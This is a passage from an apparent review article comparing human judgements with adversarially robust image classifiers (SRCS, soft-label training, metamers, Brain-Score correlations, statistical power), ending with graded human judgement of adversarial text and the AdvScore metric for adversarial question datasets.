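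People's answers also split fairly evenly within each pair of models. In the most lopsided pair, people sided with one model on 57.9% of trials and the other on 42.1%, a difference that wasn't reliable after correcting for testing six pairs. Each model therefore has many confident preferences that people don't share, and no model has clearly fewer than the others.

The simulation doesn't show what a partly human-like model would score, so an SRCS of 0.148 could reflect a modest resemblance to people or be mostly a side effect of the search.

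### Clear images, certain answers and the SRCS ceiling

Reznik and colleagues used two kinds of graded human data to test whether agreement was low because the models fail only on images that people also find doubtful. On images that all ten raters labelled alike, the four models' agreement ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. On trials that people marked "certain", it ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%. All the confidence intervals included 50%.

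The cancellation also affects this result. When all ten people agree on an image, one targeted model agrees with all of them and the other with none, so the two models' average agreement is 50% whatever the image shows. The result still shows that the models' faults are not limited to ambiguous images, because no single model did much better on the clear ones, and on every unanimous image a robust model preferred a label that all ten people rejected.

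The positive SRCS values could arise because models agree with people more often when people are sure, or because they agree more often when their own preferences are strong. The second explanation is more likely, since binary agreement didn't rise with people's confidence.

Either way, the link is weak. For the full set of 1,008 images, the lower bound of the SRCS noise ceiling was 0.736, about five times ConvNeXt-L's score. All four models also scored reliably below the lower bounds for their own targeted images.

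SRCS was reliably above zero only for the two convolutional networks, but none of the six pairwise differences in SRCS between models was significant, so the results don't establish that convolutional networks are more human-like than transformers. Swin-L's SRCS of 0.074 is close to ResNet-101's 0.102, and they fall on different sides of the significance threshold mainly because both are near it.

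The evidence is stronger on non-targeted images, where the models' answers don't have to cancel. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L both had reliably higher SRCS than both transformers, and SRCS separated four of the six pairs of models, while binary agreement separated three. The researchers don't attribute the difference to architecture, because ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the other three models and they had only one trained copy of each. Two networks of each type are also too few to support a general conclusion.

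### Training on human label distributions

Graded scores can also reveal effects of training that barely change accuracy. Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks twice, once on CIFAR-10's reference labels and once on the human label distributions from CIFAR-10H. Because CIFAR-10H covers the official test images, they trained on 9,000 of those and tested on the 50,000 images normally used for training. They also tested on less familiar pictures, including a set called ImageNet-Far, in which a zebra counts as a horse and a gazelle as a deer.

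The table gives averages over the eight networks. Cross-entropy here compares a network's output with the reference labels, so it measures how much probability the network gives to the correct answer.

| Test images | Accuracy, reference labels | Accuracy, human labels | Cross-entropy, reference labels | Cross-entropy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

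Human labels raised accuracy by only one or two points but cut cross-entropy by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far. The ImageNet-Far drop, from 2.9 to 1.8, raises the typical probability of the correct label from 0.06 ($e^{-2.9}$) to 0.17. The network still misclassifies most of the images it got wrong before, but it gives the correct label more probability.

The networks trained on human labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which is useful to anyone who acts on the probabilities. This could be because the networks learned which images are ambiguous, or because they became less confident in general, which temperature scaling could achieve without human labels.

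Another comparison helps to separate these causes. The researchers averaged the human answers within each class, so that every picture of a cat got the same soft label, and used these ten labels for further training. Training on class averages can also make a model more cautious, but it provides no information about how people judged individual pictures. For the VGG network, cross-entropy against people's answers was 0.54 after further training on reference labels, 0.42 with the class averages and 0.34 with a separate distribution for each picture. General caution and knowledge of which classes people confuse may therefore explain the drop to 0.42, but the further drop to 0.34 requires information about individual pictures.

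### The same networks under attack

Peterson and colleagues also attacked the networks after further training on either kind of label. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss. The maximum was 4, half the usual value for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Cross-entropy, reference labels | Cross-entropy, human labels | Accuracy, reference labels | Accuracy, human labels |
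|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet preact | 6.3 | 2.6 | 17% | 29% |
| Wide ResNet | 4.1 | 2.2 | 24% | 35% |
| ResNet | 6.1 | 3.1 | 15% | 23% |
| DenseNet | 6.9 | 3.0 | 17% | 19% |
| VGG | 7.9 | 4.1 | 7% | 8% |
| Shake-Shake | 4.0 | 2.1 | 39% | 39% |
| ResNext | 4.2 | 2.7 | 25% | 24% |
| PyramidNet | 5.7 | 2.8 | 22% | 19% |

Accuracy improved for five networks, fell slightly for two and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to 24.5%. Cross-entropy fell for every network, and its average halved from 5.65 to 2.83.

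A model that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every image would have a cross-entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Even after the halving, only Wide ResNet and Shake-Shake had a lower cross-entropy than that under attack. The other six networks trained on human labels gave the correct class a geometric mean probability below 0.1.

A general drop in confidence could produce the same halving. If an attacked network favours the wrong one of two classes by a logit difference of 8, its cross-entropy on that image is about 8.0. Dividing all its logits by 2 reduces this to about 4.0 without changing any predicted label. The results under attack therefore show that the networks were less confidently wrong. This is a real difference in degree, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the networks were more stable.

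FGSM is a weak test by present standards because it takes only one step. Evaluators now use many steps of PGD or the four attacks in AutoAttack. Reznik and colleagues list ResNet-101's accuracy as 46.5% under a 100-step PGD attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack finds failures that even 100 steps of PGD miss.

Peterson and colleagues also ran PGD, which reduced accuracy to 0% for every network trained on reference labels and to 1% for every network trained on human labels. Measured by robust accuracy, neither kind of training made the networks robust, even at half the usual limit. Cross-entropy rose more slowly and levelled off sooner for the networks trained on human labels. The researchers concluded that these networks take much more effort to attack successfully, but an attack that leaves 1% accuracy has already succeeded. The lower cross-entropy after that point reflects how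 confident the wrong answers are.

### Attacks that shift people's choices but not their labels

People can have graded responses that their labels don't reveal. If an attack makes an image slightly more cat-like, everyone may still call it a dog, so binary agreement and even the label distribution would stay the same. To detect this shift, researchers have to weaken the influence of the object that people plainly see.

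In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) limited viewing time to 63 or 71 milliseconds per image. A series of random patterns followed each image, and 38 people chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The researchers built the attacks to fool ten networks at once and let them change each pixel value by 32, several times the usual limit. As a control, they flipped the same change upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped change affected fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two networks that hadn't been used to build the attacks, while the unflipped attacks fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

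People made more errors on the attacked images than on the controls, but the attack might have just hidden important parts of the picture rather than moved people towards its target class. To separate these explanations, Elsayed and colleagues added trials on which both answers were wrong. For example, they might show an airplane altered towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the attack's target more often than chance for all three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage). The bias was reliable among quick answers but not among slow ones, so response time may also carry information about the degree of the effect.

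The researchers argued that the attacks hadn't changed what the images showed, since people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) complicates this with a later test that repeated the choice between cats and dogs without a time limit. People got 13.5% of the attacked images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may have come from large changes covering useful detail.

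In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes (2, 4, 8 or 16 steps per pixel value) and showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had unlimited time to decide which looked more cat-like. Both versions plainly show an omelette, so that gives no reason to prefer either.

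People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the named class slightly more often than chance. With changes of 2, they chose it on 52% of trials, while a network that hadn't been used to make the attacks chose it on 85.3%. After the earlier correction for guessing, these figures are 4% and 71%, so the attack affected people far less than it affected the network. The effect on people grew with the size of the change.

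An ordinary classification task would have missed the effect, because people made few errors when labelling single images, even with changes of 16. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt their choices between the two versions were arbitrary. On the confidence scale that Reznik and colleagues used, these people would presumably have clicked "guessing". The bias appears only when many such guesses are added together.

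Detecting such a small bias takes a lot of data. Nearly 390 people each judged 96 pairs, or about 24 for each size of change if the sizes were equally common. That makes roughly 9,300 answers per size and a standard error of about half a percentage point, small enough to distinguish 52% from 50%. With 60 people, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the same bias could easily be mistaken for chance.

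Veerabadran and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment because each has a weakness. In one, people compared two versions of a cat picture, one altered to be more cat-like and the other less, but they might just have preferred the sharper picture. In another, the control used a mirrored copy of the change, which may be harder to see. The third, the omelette design, avoids both problems because people saw the same pair of pictures but were asked different questions. Their choice depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, which wouldn't have happened if they had just picked the less distorted picture. However, the question in this version is odd, and people may interpret it in different ways.

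The design also answers one of the main objections to forced choices. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* showed that people can match labels to strange pictures by making educated guesses from features such as colour. In the omelette experiment, both pictures have nearly the same colours and shapes, so only the added changes can guide the choice. The result means that the changes contain a trace of something that both people and networks associate with cats, though people don't necessarily perceive a cat in the omelette.

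Across the three experiments, the strength of people's bias on individual images correlated weakly with the strength of a network's bias, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.29. How strongly an attack affects a network therefore only weakly predicts how strongly it will affect people on the same image.

A more sensitive question can also change how models compare. Veerabadran and colleagues made attacks with convolutional networks and with transformers, and first tested each kind on its own. People chose the target on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional networks' attacks and 52.5% with the transformers', which wasn't a significant difference. The researchers then showed both kinds side by side, aimed at the same class, and asked which picture looked more like that class. People preferred the transformers' version by 10 to 13 points (95% interval). The transformers' changes followed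 the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to favour the picture whose changes contained stronger edges (a rank correlation of 0.16).

This preference is the opposite of the pattern in the SRCS results, where the convolutional networks scored higher. However, one experiment measures whether changes designed to fool ordinarily trained networks also influence people, while the other measures whether robust models sort ambiguous pictures as people do. A network could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so neither result shows which type of network is more human-like in general.

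## Comparing human agreement with robust accuracy across models

In comparisons of many models, robust accuracy was a poor guide to human agreement, although in several experiments robust models resembled people more than ordinary models did. If more robust models reliably agreed more with people, evaluators could estimate agreement from robust accuracy, which takes only computing time to measure, instead of testing participants.

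### Robust and ordinary models on handwritten digits

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) compared nine models trained to recognize MNIST digits. Four were ordinary classifiers. Two were adversarially trained, one against changes measured with $p = \infty$ and the other with $p = 2$. The other three identified a digit by reconstructing the image or by estimating how likely each digit was to produce it.

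For each pair of models, the researchers started from random noise and changed the pixels until, for example, model A detected a 7 but no 3 and model B detected a 3 but no 7. They maximised the score

$$c(x) = \min\big\{p_A(7|x),\ 1-p_A(3|x),\ p_B(3|x),\ 1-p_B(7|x)\big\}$$

The minimum is high only if all four terms are high, so an image in which both models detect both digits gets a low score. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75.

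Thirty people looked at 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated the probability that each digit from 0 to 9 was present on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so someone who saw no digit could give all ten a zero, which a forced choice between two labels doesn't allow. The researchers rescaled the models' logits to fit ordinary test digits, which reduced the effect of general overconfidence. They then scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings over all images and digits.

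When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people. When one was the network adversarially trained with $p = 2$, the images showed traces of a digit, and people tended to see the digit that this network detected. Golan and colleagues base these observations on looking through the images for each pair, and they mention the digit traces only for the $p = 2$ network.

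However, some other models matched people better than the adversarially trained networks did. When a classifier disagreed with any of the three reconstructing or generative models, the image was almost always recognisable as the digit the other model detected. Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which learns a separate generator for each digit, predicted human ratings best. On CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a hybrid that both classifies images and models their distribution. No model fully explained people's answers.

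Agreement with people also depends on which images are tested. ABS predicts people's judgements well on images optimised from noise, but its variant Binary-ABS agreed with people on only 8% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered until people read them differently.

### Images that a network treats as equivalent

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural image, although its pixels may be very different. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should recognise the same object in both images. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses metamers to test this layer by layer.

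A metamer of a photograph starts as random noise. Gradient descent adjusts its pixels until the layer's activity matches the activity the photograph produces. A metamer was accepted only if this match was far closer than the match between two random photographs and the network gave the metamer the photograph's label. Because the network's answer is fixed in advance, only the human answer can vary. People saw each image, then a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories.

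For ten ordinarily trained networks, people recognised fewer metamers from each later stage of processing. At the last stages, recognition was close to chance (about 6% with 16 categories). Many of these images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern.

Some changes to training and architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, and Reznik and colleagues cite adversarial training as one of them. But metamers from the late stages of every model were still much harder to recognise than natural images. Feather and colleagues also found changes that made metamers more recognisable without making the model more robust.

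Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues ran a similar test in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023) and reported robust accuracy for the same networks. They too turned noise into an image that a network represents in nearly the same way as a target photograph. People then decided whether the result looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The ordinarily trained networks all had a robust accuracy of 0%.

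| Network | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | People chose the photograph (adversarial training) | People chose the photograph (ordinary training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 52.86% | 98.67% | 9.83% |
| Inception-v3 | 51.02% | 82.00% | 0.17% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.92% | 96.00% | 0.17% |
| VGG-16 | 48.36% | 38.83% | 0.17% |

Adversarial training made a very large difference for three of the networks and a smaller one for VGG-16. Among the four robust networks, robust accuracy varied by only 4.5 points, while the human score varied by 60. The two measures rank the networks in the same order except that Inception-v3 and ResNet-18 are swapped, but two random rankings of four networks would match at least this well one time in six.

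The scores also depend heavily on how the search makes its images. Nanda and colleagues added a term that pushed each image to look unlike the target photograph while the network still treated the two as equivalent. The share of images counted as resembling the target then fell to 3% or less for all four robust networks. A different term, which favoured smooth images, raised the share for the ordinary networks from 0% to between 21% and 27%. For both sets of images, Nanda and colleagues measured resemblance with LPIPS, a formula for visual similarity, rather than human judgments. LPIPS also steered the search in the first case, so part of the fall may come from flaws in the formula.

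### Small changes that also affect people

Robust models can also help researchers find small image changes that alter what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked adversarially trained networks and showed people the resulting images. The changes were small enough that researchers had expected people to ignore them. Some strongly disrupted people's ability to categorise the picture, and others moved their answers towards a category the researchers had chosen in advance.

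This effect is much stronger than that of attacks on ordinary networks. Veerabadran and colleagues used ordinarily trained networks and needed thousands of side-by-side comparisons to detect a small bias. The two experiments changed the images by different amounts and asked people different questions, so their results don't measure the advantage of robust models precisely. But the direction of the difference is consistent with the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, where an attack on a robust model also misled most raters.

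An attack can fool both a network and people even if they draw the boundary between two categories in different places. Suppose an attack turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat in ten equal steps. The network switches to "cat" at step 3 and people switch at step 8. The final picture fools both, but they disagree on steps 3 to 7, which is half of the altered pictures. Reznik and colleagues argue more generally that such effects can carry over to people even when the network is only partly like them.

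### Counting dimensions instead of comparing answers

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports one of the clearest links between robustness and a measure of alignment. The measure is the number of dimensions occupied by the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than agreement on labels.

They call this set of images the network's perceptual manifold. For "cat", it contains every possible image to which the network gives a cat probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start with random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", and stop once it passes 0.9. They then find the directions in which the samples vary and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each one, and calculate the participation ratio:

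$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If samples have a variance of 4 in each of three directions, the ratio is $12^2/48 = 3$. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is $12^2/102 \approx 1.4$, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. An ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 0% had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues call the remaining gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network with a very high-dimensional "cat" set would classify vastly more images as cats than people would. They found a similar downward trend on ImageNet.

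The samples from most networks looked like noise. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable samples of horses, dogs and deer, and its ratios for these classes were 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced no recognisable samples, and its ratios were between 1,397 and 3,016.

Part of the correlation follows from how the researchers make the samples. A tiny adjustment to the starting noise changes a non-robust network's output, so its samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every direction. Changing a robust network's output takes a larger adjustment, which replaces more of the noise with structure. The participation ratio therefore partly measures how far the search has to move an image, and robust accuracy depends on a similar distance.

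The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give 60% to 70% confidence to the test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. Temperature scaling would change which images pass the threshold but not their predicted labels, so it could change the participation ratio without changing robust accuracy.

The researchers use photographs of cats, rather than people's answers, to represent what people recognise as a cat. But people also recognise drawings, silhouettes and noisy pictures, so the real human set is larger. Even an exact match in dimension wouldn't guarantee agreement. If someone swapped a network's "cat" and "dog" outputs, the average dimension of its classes would stay the same, but it would mislabel clear pictures of cats and dogs.

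### Alignment benchmarks across many models

Hoak and colleagues tested for a general link by comparing the robust accuracy of 118 ImageNet models with their scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. They averaged the scores within three groups of benchmarks. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, and behavioural benchmarks compare its responses with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as classifying distorted photographs. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.25/255, 0.5/255 or 1/255.

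The average behavioural score explained 7.1% of the variance in robust accuracy at the smallest limit (a correlation of about 0.27). At the two larger limits, the link was not significant. Neural scores explained up to 13% of the variance and engineering scores up to 27%.

A later version of the study covered 144 models and 105 benchmarks. The table gives the share of variance in robust accuracy that each average explained.

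| Average score | Limit 0.25/255 | Limit 0.5/255 | Limit 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The decline from left to right may partly be a floor effect. Most of these models had no adversarial training, and such models lose nearly all their accuracy as attacks grow. If most models score close to zero, there is little variation left to explain. Hoak and colleagues chose limits far below the usual 4/255 for this reason, but 1/255 may already be too large for many of the models. The behavioural average also combines very different tests. One of them, error consistency on 17 kinds of altered image, depends on a model's accuracy as well as on which images it gets wrong.

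Some individual benchmarks predicted robust accuracy better than the averages did. At the largest limit, the best predictors included tests with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Models that labelled the shape tended to be more robust. Another good predictor was a benchmark that compares a model's activity with recordings of responses to natural textures in V2, an early visual area. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger limits.

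These individual results call for caution because, with 105 benchmarks and three limits, about 16 of the 315 correlations would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The scale on the researchers' chart of correlations ends at 0.4, so even a strong predictor probably shares only about 16% of its variation with robust accuracy. A preference for shape also doesn't guarantee agreement with people on each picture, since two models could both label shapes rather than textures and still confuse different shapes.

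Hoak and colleagues also mapped the 144 models, placing those with similar benchmark results close together. The robust models formed a tight cluster, while the non-robust ones were mostly scattered. They conclude that robustness is associated with a particular alignment profile. However, shared training methods could also produce such a cluster, and it shows that robust models resemble one another, not that they are closer to people.

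### Seventeen robust models on the same images

Reznik and colleagues tested most directly whether degrees of robustness matter by running the 17 non-targeted RobustBench models on all 1,008 controversial stimuli. The models' robust accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Measure | Range over the 17 models | Noise ceiling (lower to upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary agreement | 60.7% to 73.2% | 85.9% to 88.1% |
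| SRCS | 0.278 to 0.516 | 0.736 to 0.791 |

All 17 models did better than chance on both measures, unlike the four targeted models on their own images. All 17 also fell reliably short of the lower bound of the noise ceiling. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14.0 points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Pairs of models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, so a robust model was no better at predicting another robust model than at predicting a person. The images make this result more likely, because robust models disagree about them by design.

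The researchers correlated both agreement measures with the models' number of parameters, accuracy on clean images, and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.312 to 0.147, and none was significant. The researchers left out AutoAttack accuracy because it ranked the models in almost the same order as PGD accuracy did.

SRCS separated the models clearly, with the highest score nearly twice the lowest, but robust accuracy didn't explain the differences. Binary agreement wasn't linked to robust accuracy either, so using confidence didn't change the result in this comparison. The models' positions relative to people are also similar on the two measures. The best model's SRCS is 70% of the lower bound, and its binary agreement is 65% of the way from chance to the lower bound.

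There is also no sign of a link between robust accuracy and agreement with people among the four models used to make the images. On their non-targeted images, ResNet-101 agreed with people reliably more often than Swin-L did, although its robust accuracy is lower (42.2% versus 62.3%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because each model's non-targeted images come from disagreements among the other three, so the two models were scored on partly different images.

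### A difference between groups and a trend within one

The evidence for a link between human agreement and robust accuracy comes mostly from comparing robust models with ordinary ones, but Reznik and colleagues compared robust models with one another. Both results can be true if adversarial training makes a model more human-like but further gains in robust accuracy make it only slightly more so. The table shows a hypothetical example with five ordinary and five robust models.

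| Ordinary model | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people | Robust model | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 6 | 40% | 66% |
| 2 | 0% | 52% | 7 | 45% | 70% |
| 3 | 0% | 54% | 8 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 0% | 56% | 9 | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 0% | 58% | 10 | 60% | 66% |

The correlation between robust accuracy and agreement is 0.93 over all ten models but exactly zero among the five robust ones. An evaluator can therefore predict that a robust model agrees with people more than an ordinary model does, but knowing its exact robust accuracy does not improve the prediction.

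Such a pattern could plausibly arise because an ordinary network relies on faint features that people don't notice. Adversarial training makes those features useless, so the network has to use larger structures that people also see. Raising robust accuracy from 50% to 60% would then mainly keep more labels stable near the training photographs, without directly constraining the category boundaries elsewhere.

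The studies also differ in their threat models. The robust networks that did well in the studies by Golan and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues were trained against changes measured with $p = 2$. All 21 robust models that Reznik and colleagues tested were built to resist changes of up to 4/255 measured with $p = \infty$, and the researchers leave open whether other kinds of robustness would track human agreement better. Hoak and colleagues also used $p = \infty$, but their attacks were at most a quarter as large.

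Studies also measure human agreement in different ways. Metamer studies test whether people recognise the object in an image built so that the network labels it correctly. Perturbation studies test whether people's answers change in the same direction as the network's. Reznik and colleagues tested which of two categories people prefer for pictures near a disputed boundary, and the Brain-Score average combines dozens of other comparisons. A model could score well on one of these measures and poorly on another, as the related designs ABS and Binary-ABS did.

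### How little 17 models can detect

The lack of a significant correlation among the 17 models is weak evidence that no correlation exists. A standard way to put an interval around a correlation $r$ from $n$ models is to convert it to

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = -0.31$ and $n = 17$, $z$ is −0.32 with a standard error of 0.27. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from −0.84 to 0.20, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.69 to 0.20. For the highest of the six estimates, 0.147, the interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.59. The data are therefore compatible with a strong negative correlation, no correlation or a fairly strong positive one. The true intervals for rank correlations are slightly wider.

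The next table uses the same approximation to show how often a study of 17 models would find a correlation significant at the 5% level, without correcting for testing six correlations.

| True correlation | Chance of detecting it with 17 models | Models needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 54% | about 30 |

Even these figures assume that the models are independent, and many aren't. RobustBench's names for the 17 models show that 13 come from only four papers. Models from the same paper usually share much of their training recipe, so these 17 provide less information than 17 unrelated models would.

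Range restriction makes a link harder to find as well. A correlation shrinks when a study includes only a narrow part of the scale, because the differences of interest become small relative to everything else that varies between models. If the correlation over a wide range is $R$, the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around the line is constant, the correlation in a narrower group is

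$$r = \frac{Rk}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + R^2k^2}}$$

where $k$ is the standard deviation of robust accuracy in the narrow group divided by that in the wide one. The 17 models' AutoAttack accuracies have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Adding 17 ordinary models at 0% would raise it to about 26, so $k \approx 0.27$. A correlation of 0.6 over all 34 models would then shrink to about 0.20 among the robust ones, and a study of 17 models would detect it only 12% of the time.

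A weak trend and no trend would therefore look much the same in these data, but the data do limit how much agreement could rise with robust accuracy. The models' agreement rates span 12.5 points, which for a group of 17 suggests a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the true correlation with robust accuracy were 0.59, the top of the most favourable interval, each extra point of robust accuracy would go with about 0.3 points of agreement. Closing the 14-point gap to people would then take about 47 more points of robust accuracy, which would put an average model at about 98%. This is a rough estimate that assumes a linear trend, but it supports the view of Reznik and colleagues that we shouldn't expect further gains on RobustBench alone to close the gap.

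### A test that could separate the explanations

The human answers to the 1,008 images are public, so researchers can add models without recruiting more people. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary models on these images. Adding ordinary models and models trained against limits smaller than 4/255 would widen the range of robust accuracy. If agreement jumps between ordinary and weakly robust models and then levels off, the contrast between the two groups explains most of the earlier findings. If agreement keeps rising with robust accuracy, the 17 models were too few or too similar to show the trend.

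Published models also differ in architecture, training data and size, so collecting more of them would not isolate the effect of robustness. A cleaner design would train one architecture against several perturbation limits, such as 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with the same data and schedule. Training with several random initializations at each limit would show how much agreement varies between models that are otherwise trained the same way.

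The choice of images would still matter, because all 1,008 come from disagreements between four robust models. They may be unusually hard for models trained in similar ways and less so for ordinary models, which might then appear more human-like than they would on other images. To check this, researchers could run the same models on photographs with random distortions of graded strength and collect several human answers for each photograph. They could then compare the correlation between human agreement and robust accuracy across the two sets of images, using the same agreement scores for both.

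## Graded disagreement in text and in attacks on language models

Text has no counterpart to the 4/255 limit on pixel changes, because readers can see any edit. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, note that the difference between an original sentence and an attacked one is usually obvious when the two are side by side. A tiny edit can also reverse the meaning, as when deleting one letter turns "never dull" into "ever dull". People therefore have to establish whether the edited text still means the same thing, and what the right answer to it is, before they can call a model's answer wrong. An edit that changes the right answer makes the example invalid, as it would for an image.

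People can judge a change of meaning in degrees. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), online participants rated the sentiment of original and edited reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with an average of 3.55 raters per text. A review whose average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.4 would still count as positive in a test with only positive and negative categories, although it had moved by 30% of the scale. SRCS is also suitable when people and a model both choose between two sentences, since Golan and colleagues first devised it for sentence judgements.

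### How much harder a question is for models

In question answering, people and models write an answer instead of choosing a label, and their disagreement appears as a difference in how often each group is right. Adversarial question datasets contain questions meant to be easy for people and hard for models. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2025) proposes AdvScore, which measures how well a question fits this description.

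AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each participant's skill and each question's difficulty from who answered what correctly. The chance that participant $i$ (a person or a model) answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_j(\beta_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the participant's skill and $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The discriminability $\gamma_j$ determines how quickly the chance rises with skill. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. Skill hardly helps with such a question, so $\gamma_j$ is close to zero and everyone's chance is close to 50%.

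To compare people with models, the researchers take the people with above-average skill for a person and the models with above-average skill for a model. They average the skill within each group, which gives $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$, and calculate

$$\mu_j = p_j(\beta_H) - p_j(\beta_M), \qquad \mathrm{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

The margin $\mu_j$ is positive if skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer correctly. The penalty $\delta_j$, meant to identify poorly written questions, is the mean deviation of the predicted chances among experts, the people at least one standard deviation above average. The bonus $\kappa_j$ is larger for questions that better separate strong participants from weak ones. Sung and colleagues define it through the area under an information curve, which equals $\gamma_j$ when $\gamma_j$ is positive, so $\kappa_j = 1-e^{-\gamma_j}$.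 A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

The table compares two invented questions of difficulty 0. Skilled people have an average skill of 1, and skilled models have an average skill of −1. The two experts have skills of 1.5 and 2.5.

| | Clear question | Vague question |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability $\gamma$ | 2 | 0.2 |
| Skilled people's chance of a correct answer | 0.881 | 0.550 |
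| Skilled models' chance | 0.119 | 0.450 |
| Margin $\mu$ | 0.762 | 0.100 |
| Penalty $\delta$ | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Bonus $\kappa$ | 0.865 | 0.181 |
| AdvScore | 1.392 | 0.115 |

The vague question scores far lower, but almost none of the difference comes from the penalty. AdvScore lowers the scores of vague questions mainly through their small margin and bonus. The penalty $\delta$ measures the spread of predicted chances, so it can be near zero on a question so vague that every expert has a 50% chance. It also can't exceed 0.5, so it never removes more than a third of the score.

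AdvScore also can't identify some questions within a dataset as easier for people and others as easier for models. The formula uses the same $\theta_j$ and $\gamma_j$ for both groups, so whenever $\gamma_j$ is positive, the margin is positive if $\beta_H$ is larger than $\beta_M$ and negative if it is smaller. On a question about the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered, people were right 45.2% of the time and models 16.7%. The question's score is still −0.365, because the skilled models were better than the skilled people on the dataset as a whole. Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading, but the cases could equally be evidence that a single skill scale is too simple to compare people with models.

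### What AdvScore found from 2020 to 2024

Sung and colleagues applied the score to four datasets, using answers from ten language models and from people. The abstract gives the total number of human responses as 9,347, but the body of the paper gives 10,391 for one dataset alone. They built one of the four datasets, AdvQA, themselves. Expert trivia writers composed 399 questions while watching several systems try to answer them, and editing and feedback from human players reduced these to 182.

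| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | Penalty | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
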